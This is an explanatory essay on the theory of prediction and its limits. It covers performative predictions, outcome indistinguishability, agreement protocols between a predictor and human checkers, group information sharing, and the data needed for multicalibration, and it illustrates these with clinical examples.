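Even when every outcome is recorded, a prediction may have helped to cause or prevent the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought the effect made reliable economic forecasts impossible, and notes that traffic forecasts can be self-defeating. In medicine, prevention is often the purpose of a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes that doctors may predict an illness in order to prevent it.

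Suppose 40% of patients with a certain record will have a heart attack if untreated and 20% if treated, and doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.3. If the predictor outputs 0.4, doctors treat all these patients and 20% have heart attacks. A board comparing predictions with outcomes finds an advantage of 0.2, although the prediction was right about untreated patients and led to the right treatment. If the hospital retrains the predictor to output 0.2, the doctors stop treating these patients and 40% have heart attacks, so no single prediction can match the heart attack rate that follows it.

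*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a predictor can still always achieve outcome indistinguishability when outcomes depend on its predictions, if it may randomise and the tests respond continuously to changes in the prediction. The method makes predictions one at a time and corrects its rule after each outcome, then, for each new case, uses one of its past rules chosen at random. It needs no knowledge of how predictions affect outcomes. For 100 tests, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound calls for about 177,000 predictions with their outcomes.

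Such a predictor can be useless or worse. For the heart patients, it could predict 0.3 for a random half and 0.301 for the rest, and doctors would treat only the second half. Of every 100 patients, 20 of the 50 untreated and 10 of the 50 treated would have heart attacks. That total of 30 matches the average prediction, so a test that treats 0.3 and 0.301 almost alike would detect practically no error. Predicting 0.4 for everyone fails the test, but doctors would then treat all 100 patients, and only 20 would have heart attacks.

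In a more abstract example from Perdomo, a predictor that always answers about 1/2 passes such tests after deployment, with a mean squared error of about 0.25. Always predicting 0 would have pushed the outcomes so close to 0 that the error would have been 0.01. Passing therefore doesn't show that the predictions did any good.

One remedy, from *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), is to predict the outcome separately for each possible decision. The heart patients then each get two predicted risks, 0.4 without treatment and 0.2 with it, and both can be correct. To estimate these risks, a hospital needs patients with the same record who received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their risk. This again requires randomised decisions, or doctors who differ in how readily they treat.

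Chatbot advice raises the same difficulty. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships. Someone who leaves a job on such advice can judge how their life went afterwards, but not how it would have gone had they stayed. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots, as Liang and colleagues did, can show which chatbot's advice turns out better on average, but not whether a particular person should have stayed in their job.

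## What checkers learn by consulting each other

Someone who doubts a piece of advice can ask another person instead of waiting for the consequences. By talking, both may end up knowing more than either did before, and a group of checkers can catch a predictor that no member could catch alone.

Suppose a clinic gives each patient one of two drugs, numbered 0 and 1. Each patient also has one of two variants of an enzyme, numbered 0 and 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The treatment works (Y = 1) exactly when the two numbers differ. The record contains only a random registration number, and the predictor assigns everyone a 1/2 probability that the treatment works. The doctor knows which drug each patient takes, and a laboratory technician knows which enzyme variant each patient has.

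The treatment works for half the patients on each drug. The prediction of 1/2 is correct given everything the doctor knows, so by the advantage formula the doctor has no advantage. The same is true of the technician. But if the doctor names the drug, which takes one bit, the technician can work out whether the treatment succeeded and accept a file only if its outcome matches. This test has an advantage of 1/2, the largest possible against a predictor that always answers 1/2.

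Neither the drug nor the variant alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they carry 0.69 nats. A limit on what each checker knows about the outcome therefore doesn't limit what the checkers know together.

### How much talk it takes to agree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two *Bayesians*, people who update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, cannot knowingly disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities. If each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have learned different facts and neither knows what evidence the other has.

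The doctor and the technician usually have to state their probabilities more than once to reach agreement. The technician learns something about the doctor's facts from the doctor's number and revises, and the doctor then learns something from the revised number. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that if two Bayesians take turns stating their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to reach estimates that differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree to within 0.25 in three cases out of four, they need at most 64 messages, however much each of them knows.

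The proof tracks the mean squared error. A listener could repeat the speaker's estimate, so the listener's new estimate is at least as accurate on average. Its mean squared error is lower than the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message removes more than δε² from an error that starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero.

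Real arguments rarely go like this. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Few people expect that when they argue. The calculations are also much too hard for anyone to do. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation, but the time this takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1.

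### Agreement without accuracy

The doctor and the technician at the clinic each put the chance of success at 1/2, whatever the drug or the variant. They already agree, so telling each other that number reveals nothing, however often they repeat it. Comparing their forecasts wouldn't help either, since both would give 1/2 for every patient.

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use the same two-bit puzzle to show that agreement can be worthless. They find that agreement is informative when the two people's facts are *substitutes*, meaning that each fact is worth less to someone who already has the other. They measure a fact's worth by how much it reduces mean squared error, so learning the doctor's fact must reduce the error of someone who knows the technician's fact by no more than it reduces the error of someone who doesn't. This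 must hold however the conversation has narrowed down what each of them might know.

If two nurses separately hear the same patient mention coughing blood, their reports satisfy the condition, because the second report adds nothing to the first. The drug and the variant violate it badly, because learning the drug reduces the squared error by 0.25 for someone who knows the variant and by nothing for anyone else.

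When the condition holds, any conversation that brings two Bayesians' estimates close together also brings them close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. If a and b are their estimates and the average of (a − b)²/4 is at most ε, the mean squared distance of each from the fully informed estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). For this bound to guarantee a mean squared distance of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, ε has to be one in a billion, so the two estimates must typically be within about 0.00006 of each other. A checker with such an estimate would have an advantage within 0.1 of what complete sharing would give.

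If the condition fails by some amount, the bound increases by the same amount. For the drug and the variant, that amount is 0.25, which equals the mean squared error of always answering 1/2.

### Calibration in place of rationality

People don't reason like Aumann's Bayesians, and a doctor and a prediction model hardly share a prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a much weaker requirement is enough for agreement. In its protocol, a new case arrives each day. The model outputs a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they alternate until the two probabilities are within ε. The outcome is then revealed to both.

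The requirement is *conversation calibration*. Among all cases in which the model has just predicted 0.3 and the doctor replies 0.6, about 60% should have outcome 1. The same should hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the model's replies to the doctor. This resembles multicalibration with groups defined by the other party's most recent prediction. It doesn't depend on the earlier conversation, which greatly reduces the number of past cases needed to check it.

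Aaronson's argument still works. In the cases where the model predicted 0.3, the doctor predicted 0.6 and 60% had outcome 1, the model's mean squared error is 0.33 and the doctor's is 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.3 and 0.6. Each round of disagreement therefore makes the predictions more accurate, and this can't continue for long. Over a long enough run of days, the parties agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. That is 1,000 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. If they exchange only recommended actions, such as which treatment to give, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Both results hold without any assumptions about where the cases come from.

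But two checkers who always say 1/2 about the drug and the variant are perfectly calibrated and agree at once. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a requirement and a condition to get accuracy as well as agreement.

The requirement is that, within every group of cases that share the same last two messages, each party's predictions are at least as accurate as the best rule in some class of rules that use only that party's information. The condition, called *weak learning*, involves a class of joint rules, which use both parties' information. Whenever some joint rule predicts better than a constant does, a rule in one party's own class must also do at least slightly better than a constant. If both hold, the average squared error of the final predictions comes arbitrarily close to that of the best joint rule, given enough cases and long enough conversations,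 even though the parties never show each other their information.

Linear rules with bounded coefficients meet the condition. A linear rule over both parties' facts is the sum of a part based on the doctor's facts and a part based on the technician's. If the sum varies with the outcome, at least one part must vary with it too, and whoever has that part can start the conversation. However, whether two bits differ depends on their product, and neither party can compute any part of that product alone. The theorem still applies to the clinic, but it guarantees only the accuracy of the best linear rule, which in this case answers 1/2 for everyone.

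The parties also need to talk in turns, because combining their first opinions may not be enough. Suppose a nurse reads a blood-pressure cuff that shows the true pressure plus an error, and a technician who tested the cuff knows the error. Before they talk, the technician can only predict the average pressure for every patient, so combining the two first opinions cannot correct the reading. Once the nurse states a prediction, the technician can infer the reading from it and subtract the error. *Collaborative Prediction* proves that such cases exist even when the best rule for each party, and for both together, is linear.

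The theorem's requirement is easier for the model to meet than for doctors. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* includes an efficient way to make any existing model calibrated relative to its conversations, whoever it talks to, but no such procedure exists for doctors. Doctors who count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did, don't meet the requirement, so the theorem doesn't cover their conversations.

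### Conversations limited to a few words

Exchanging recommended actions produces agreement in fewer rounds than exchanging probabilities, but the agreement may be worse. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct a problem that separates the two. It has three random signs b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1. The doctor knows b₁ and b₃ and the technician knows b₂. The probability that a treatment works is

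0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the signs are +1, −1 and +1. The true probability is then 0.45, so the right answer is "no". The table shows what each party says in the two kinds of conversation.

| Round | Speaker | Stating probabilities | Stating only yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | Technician | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | Doctor | 0.45 | Yes |

The technician's 0.55 reveals b₂ to the doctor, who can then use b₃. A "yes" from the technician reveals nothing, because the technician would have said "yes" with the other value of b₂ too. The yes-or-no conversation therefore never gets beyond the first sign and ends in the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Exchanging probabilities works here only because b₁ gives the doctor some initial evidence. Without the first term, the doctor would open with 0.5, and the conversation would stall, as it does at the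 clinic.

Shi and colleagues then had pairs of AI agents solve six-by-six mazes, with each agent seeing a different half of the squares. Small models trained on the task improved over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged only proposed moves. Four of OpenAI's older language models mostly did no better when they exchanged probabilities stated in words than when they exchanged moves. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability using the previous message, as conversation calibration requires. After four rounds, this at least doubled the average success rate of all four models.

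Part of that gain comes from the layout of the mazes, which run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even chance of down or right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the correction did, though the correction did slightly better with GPT-5. For two of the models, passing on the full written response brought the success rate close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map.

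In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) consider two parties with different observations who exchange bits before someone acts on what they said. They ask whether a better conversation exists and how hard it is to find, and they find that agreement can be a very poor guide to the correct action. Suppose each party has a random number from 0 to 99, and the correct action is to name the last two digits of the sum. If the reward for a correct 0 is slightly higher than for other correct answers, both parties favour 0 whatever numbers they have. They agree immediately, go on agreeing, and are right 1% of the time. If one party sent the other its number, which takes seven bits, they would always be right.

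Agreement can also break down after lasting a long time. In another of their examples, two parties have numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are either equal or one apart, and each round both say which they think is more likely. Both say "different" unless one of them has 1 or 1,000. If both say "different", that rules out 1 and 1,000, so 2 and 999 become the ends of the range in the next round. If their numbers are near the middle, they agree on "different" for hundreds of rounds before anyone says "same". They could have settled the question with two bits by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

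Bedaywi and colleagues give a method that does not rely on agreement. It sorts each party's observations into coarse categories, chosen so that no short conversation could distinguish the simplified problem from the original. Each party then announces its category. If a k-bit conversation achieves a certain reward, the method finds a conversation of at most about 2^(2k)/δ² bits whose reward is within δ of it. The conversation is shorter when there are few possible actions. With two actions and a δ of 0.1, a problem that two bits would solve takes on the order of 800 bits. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a perfect conversation of fewer than 2^(k−2) bits, even when k bits would be enough. For k = 12, that limit is 1,024 bits.

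This works under weaker assumptions than either substitutes or weak learning, and it covers the case of the drug and the variant. But it requires a full table of the probability of every pair of observations and the value of each action given that pair. A clinic could write that table for two drugs and two variants, but nobody could write one for everything a patient might say to a doctor.

### Fooling each member and fooling the panel

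A panel whose members share what they know can have an advantage against a predictor even when no single member or smaller group has one. Suppose ten checkers each hold one random bit, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Any nine who share their bits have no advantage against a prediction of 1/2, but all ten together have an advantage of 1/2. A certificate for a panel therefore has to treat everything its members know as a single piece of side information.

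Consulting each other makes side information much harder to forge. In the regenerated-Z audit, a program invents side information to match the predictor's outcome. If it invented the drug and the variant separately, it would choose each by a fair coin toss. The doctor checking the drugs and the technician checking the variants would each notice nothing wrong, but if they compared records, they would find that the treatment had worked for the wrong patients half the time. The program must therefore invent both facts together, so the computation it needs depends on the total number of bits. Ten checkers with ten bits each who pool their knowledge are as hard to fool as one checker with a hundred bits, which makes the forgery infeasible.

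### How well real groups share what they know

All of this assumes that people will tell each other what matters, and psychologists have found that they often don't. The standard experiment, the *hidden profile*, goes back to work by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a typical design, in which three people choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad. Everyone learns A's three bad points and B's three good ones. The experimenters divide the rest, so each person learns only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones. Each person therefore sees more bad points than good in A and more good than bad in B, and prefers B, the worse candidate.

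Voting can't correct this, even if more confident votes count for more. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who all know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect and each know a different fact that points to innocence. Each of them leans towards "guilty", so any weighted vote also comes out "guilty". If they pooled their evidence, they would count three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

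Checkers seldom list their side information when they consult each other. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on what everyone already knew, but did not necessarily bring up more of what only one person knew.

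One reason is that a fact known to several members has more chances to be mentioned than a fact known to only one. Members also tend to bargain over their first preferences, which in these experiments are wrong by design. Better discussion would remove only part of the problem. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, estimated how well groups would do if nothing went wrong in the discussion. Real groups did better than their members' average before the discussion but worse than this estimate, and even by this estimate groups would not always find the best option. People may still hold on to their original opinion after hearing a new fact.

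These experiments probably exaggerate how badly ordinary groups do, because the experimenters arrange the facts so that first impressions mislead. Checkers at a hospital may start out leaning toward the right answer. But the clinic's task is harder than a hidden profile in one respect. A juror can see that an alibi matters, whereas the doctor has no reason to think the drug helps predict who recovers, and so no reason to mention it.

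Poor discussion protects a predictor only while people have to combine the information themselves. If the clinic merges the doctor's list of drugs with the technician's list of variants, a program that tries simple combinations of columns will find the rule. After twenty patients, the chance that a given wrong rule fits every outcome is about one in a million.

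## Restoring the guarantee by recording what checkers know

If the clinic merges its lists of drugs and enzyme variants, it can also give the merged table to the predictor. The predictor can then assign every patient a probability of 0 or 1, and the doctor and technician who used to catch its errors by combining what they knew no longer have an advantage over it. Side information breaks the guarantee only while it is missing from the representation, so the obvious repair is to record it and train the predictor on it.

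### Adding facts and continuing to train

*Outcome Indistinguishability* briefly outlines this repair. The developers collect new cases that include the extra facts and append those facts to the old record. They keep the existing predictor as a starting point but let the tests use the longer record. Some tests will probably now detect errors in the predictions, so the developers resume finding such tests and correcting the predictions. Dwork and colleagues argue that this repair can't happen too many times, because any new facts that make the tests much stronger also allow the predictions to move significantly closer to the truth.

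They don't say how many times, but a small change to their argument gives a number. Their proof tracks the distance between the predictions and the true probabilities given the representation. Recording Z changes those probabilities from q(X) to q(X, Z), so the distance can jump. The mean squared error against the outcomes themselves, E(Y − p)², stays the same because recording Z changes neither the outcomes nor the current predictions.

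Suppose a test has an advantage a above the tolerance e. As before, g(X, Z) describes how the test's answer changes with the outcome, and it lies between −1 and 1. Choose its sign so that E(g · (Y − p)) = a. Now add e · g to every prediction, and replace any result below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1, which can only bring it closer to the outcome. The mean squared error falls by at least

2e · E(g · (Y − p)) − e² · E(g²) ≥ 2ea − e² ≥ e².

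A predictor that answers 1/2 for everyone has a mean squared error of 1/4, and the error can't fall below zero. The predictor can therefore be updated at most 1/(4e²) times, or 100 times for a tolerance e of 0.05. This limit covers all updates, however often the developers extend the record. Each new kind of fact that gives some checker an advantage above 0.05 requires at least one of the 100 updates.

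The actual number of updates is often much smaller. The nurse who guesses outcomes correctly 80% of the time has an advantage of 0.30 against a prediction of 1/2. If the hospital records the guesses, five updates of 0.05 move the predictions to 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the guess, and the nurse's advantage falls to 0.05.

In the X-ray example, a single update restores the guarantee at a tolerance of 0.05. It changes the prediction from 0.3 to 0.35 for the tenth of patients who cough up blood and to 0.25, the correct figure, for the rest. This reduces the doctor's advantage from 0.09 to 0.04. However, the predicted risk for the patients who cough up blood is still less than half the true risk of 0.75. At a tolerance of 0.01, their prediction would have to be within 0.1 of the true risk, but the limit on the number of updates rises to 2,500.

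### When the limit holds

The hospital has to record the new fact for every patient. Suppose doctors write down a bloody cough only half the time, at random. A blank then usually means the patient has no such cough, but sometimes means nobody wrote it down, and the correct prediction for patients with a blank is about 0.28. A doctor who has spoken to the patients still has an advantage of 0.047, about half of the original 0.09, over a predictor that uses the field as well as possible.

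The record must also never lose a field. If the hospital stops recording the cough, the predictor has to go back to 0.3 for everyone. The mean squared error then rises from 0.1875 to 0.21, which undoes progress from earlier updates. A change in the patient population may also make the error jump, and the count of updates then starts again.

Predictions that influence outcomes also undermine the argument, because an update that would have reduced the error on past patients may increase it on future ones. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues exclude both such predictions and changing populations from their results.

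Even when all these conditions hold, the repair takes time. If the outcome is five-year survival and a hospital adds a new scan to its records today, then for the next five years the only patients with both the scan and a known outcome will be those who have died. During that time, doctors can use the scan but the predictor can't learn from it.

### Recording only the verdict

It is cheaper to record the checker's conclusion than everything behind it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* gives a method for this that works with any class of models:

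1. Sort past cases into groups whose members look alike to every model in the class.
2. Within each group, fit a simple rule, such as a straight line, that predicts the outcome Y from the expert's verdict Ŷ.
3. For a new case, find its group, ask the expert for a verdict and apply that group's rule.

Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, the best straight-line prediction from Ŷ has a mean squared error at least 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α lower than that of any model in the class, where α is the largest covariance with the outcome that any model in the class still has within the group. Predicting the group's average for everyone gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of Y, and no model in the class can improve on that by more than 2α. The best line improves on it by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Because Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the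 improvement is at least 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

The nurse's guesses have a covariance of 0.15 with the outcomes, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.09. The fitted line predicts 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the guess, and the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. For the emergency-room physicians, the estimated advantage of 0.04 corresponds to an average covariance of 0.02. If the covariance were the same in every group, the guaranteed improvement would be only 0.0016.

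The method treats the expert's verdict as evidence instead of adopting it. In the study of collapsed lungs, one radiologist introduced more errors than they corrected among the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms had called ill. Of the patients this radiologist cleared, 59% had the condition, compared with 78% of the others. Predicting 0.59 and 0.78 instead of the group's average of 0.72 reduces the mean squared error on these patients from 0.203 to 0.196.

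The verdict can also be a doctor's free-text notes. A program first turns the notes into a number between 0 and 1. The same result holds with that number in place of Ŷ, provided that no linear rescaling would make the number much more accurate.

A predictor that has the checker's verdict may still fail if the checker also knows how reliable that verdict is in each case. Suppose the nurse is certain about half the patients and always right about them, but right only 60% of the time about the rest. The nurse is right 80% of the time overall, so a predictor given only the guess predicts 0.8 or 0.2. The nurse knows that these predictions are off by 0.2 for every patient, too cautious for the half the nurse is certain about and too confident for the rest. Recording the guess reduces the nurse's advantage only from 0.30 to 0.20, and asking the nurse for a probability would remove the rest.

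Even recording probabilities would add nothing at the clinic, because the doctor and the technician would both say 1/2 every time. The record has to include the drug and the enzyme variant themselves.

### Users who decide when to follow the model

Doctors also use their side information to decide when to ignore a prediction. Alur and colleagues give the example of one doctor who overrides a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who does so for patients aged 65 or over. The first doctor needs a score that is accurate for patients without high blood pressure, and the second needs a score that is accurate for patients under 65. If users could follow the score in any pattern, only a perfectly accurate score would suit them all, because someone might follow it in exactly the cases where it is wrong.

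Suppose each user decides when to follow the prediction by a simple rule, a function π(X) from a limited class such as short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the record. The developers sort patients into groups within which the outcome's covariance with each rule π(X), and with each product f(X) · π(X) of a model and a rule, is at most α in absolute value. Alur and colleagues prove that predicting each group's average is then nearly optimal for every user. On the cases where a user follows the prediction, its mean squared error exceeds that of any of the models f by at most 6α divided by the share of the group for which the user follows it. With an α of 0.001, this bound is 0.012 for a user who follows half the group's predictions and 0.12 for one who follows a twentieth.

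The proof requires that a user's choice of which advice to follow depend only on X. For the patients with random registration numbers, α is zero because nothing in the record predicts the outcome, so the theorem implies that no fixed prediction beats 1/2, whatever part of the advice a user follows. But suppose the nurse acts independently on patients expected to have outcome 1 and follows the model for the others. Only 20% of those others have outcome 1, so predicting 1/2 for them gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while a constant prediction of 0.2 would give 0.16.

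If the hospital collects the nurse's guess before showing the prediction and adds it to the record, the choice depends only on information the predictor also has, so the theorem applies again, with the longer record as X.

### How many cases a longer record needs

Adding facts to a record lets checkers sort patients into more groups, and the predictor has to be right about all of them. Several papers from 2026 calculate how much data this requires. For each group, they add up the calibration errors at all predicted values, weighting each error by the share of all patients who are in the group and receive that prediction. The predictor's multicalibration error is the largest of these totals, and it must be at most ε.

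*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of past cases multicalibration needs grows as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration needs only 1/ε², since a predictor can estimate the overall average and give it to everyone. For an ε of 0.01, ignoring constants, multicalibration needs a million cases and plain calibration needs 10,000. With a few fixed groups, multicalibration also needs a number of cases that grows only as 1/ε². For example, three groups divide the patients into at most eight cells, and estimating the average in every cell takes about 8/ε² cases in total.

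The proof constructs about 1/ε kinds of patients whose risks rise in small steps, with a message encoded in slight shifts to some of those risks. A small collection of groups forces any multicalibrated predictor to get the risks almost exactly right, so its predictions reveal the message. Detecting a shift of about ε in the risk for one kind of patient takes about 1/ε² patients of that kind, and there are about 1/ε kinds.

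The methods that first achieved this rate produced randomised predictors, which can give two identical patients different numbers. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, achieve it with a predictor that gives each record a fixed number. For |G| groups, their method needs about (1/ε + ln |G|)/ε² cases. They also show that outcome indistinguishability against a finite list A of tests needs only about ln |A|/ε² cases in total. The simplest version of Dwork and colleagues' procedure needs about 1/ε² times as many, because it uses new cases for every round of corrections, since each round's predictions depend on the earlier data.

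*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers classes with too many groups to list. An algorithm can search them only through a training procedure, which takes weighted examples and returns the rule that fits them best. This approach takes about d/ε³ cases, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can divide in every possible way. An algorithm with unlimited computing power needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². Okoroafor proves that, over a wide range of d, any algorithm restricted to a practical number of training runs needs the larger number of cases for at least one class.

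The table applies these formulas to an ε of 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors other than ln |G|.

| How checkers may define groups | 100 fields | 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| By the values of any three yes-or-no fields | 14,000 | 16,000 |
| By linear rules, with unlimited computation | 48,000 | 410,000 |
| By linear rules, through a training procedure | 810,000 | 8 million |

A hospital can therefore add hundreds of fields without needing many more cases, if checkers combine only a few fields at a time. If checkers can define groups by any rule, even twenty yes-or-no fields require about 290 million cases, and each additional field doubles that number.

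Okoroafor shows that for some classes, an algorithm can efficiently train a multicalibrated predictor, but under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can closely estimate the multicalibration error of a predictor that someone else supplies. An auditor can avoid this problem by using *swap multicalibration*, a stricter standard that allows a different group for each predicted value, because a training procedure is enough to measure swap multicalibration error.

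### What nobody can write down

Some of what checkers know is never entered in a record. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur and colleagues point to the emergency physician's "gestalt", an overall impression that draws on subjective factors, training and intuition. A physician may see that a patient looks ill without being able to say why. Recording the physician's verdict captures part of this impression. A video of the examination might capture more, but it would also give checkers far more ways to define groups, so the hospital would need more cases.

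Other facts are easy to write down, but the person who knows them has promised not to. If the predictor uses such a fact, leaving it out of the visible record may not keep it secret. Once the X-ray predictor has learned about bloody coughs, it gives 0.75 to patients who have one and 0.25 to otherwise identical patients who don't. Anybody who sees the number next to the rest of the record can work out what the patient told the doctor. A hospital that keeps such facts out of the predictor protects the patient's privacy, but the doctor still has the advantage of knowing them.

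Facts that arise after a prediction can't be inputs to it. A biopsy result can help train the predictor for later patients or support a new prediction for the same patient, but it doesn't change the original prediction. A board member who remembers how the patient fared will always be able to spot that prediction's errors.

One can reasonably reply that a prediction should not be blamed for this. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who looks at a photograph of a skin condition and correctly judges that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor's belief was still rational given the photograph, and calling it an error confuses what the doctor could have known with what happened later. By the same reasoning, a certificate could state a date and cover only checkers who use facts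 available by then. The hospital would still need to have recorded those facts.

### Uses that need only an average or a comparison

Many users, like the insurer who sees only the records, don't need a guarantee that holds against the best-informed checker. A hospital with 1,000 typical patients whose correct predicted risk is 0.3 can plan for about 300 cancers, give or take 30.

Other guarantees compare a predictor with a stated set of alternatives. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) considers someone who must choose among options using an imperfect predictor of their values. Even an unbiased predictor can lead to the wrong choice nearly every time. The paper adjusts the predictor so that picking the option with the highest predicted value does at least as well as the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use the original predictions. Gopalan and Hu also note that acting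 on predictions leads to low losses when the predictions are multicalibrated over a rich class of groups. A doctor with side information may do better than every rule in the class, but the guarantee relative to those rules still holds.

Mistaking an average guarantee for an individual one does harm. *Conformal prediction* gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Hullman and colleagues, who study the method, found that applied papers sometimes describe this as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. But the lists could be right for nine-tenths of patients and wrong for everyone in the remaining tenth. A doctor who can tell from a conversation that a patient belongs to that tenth should disregard the list, even though the 90% figure is correct across all patients.
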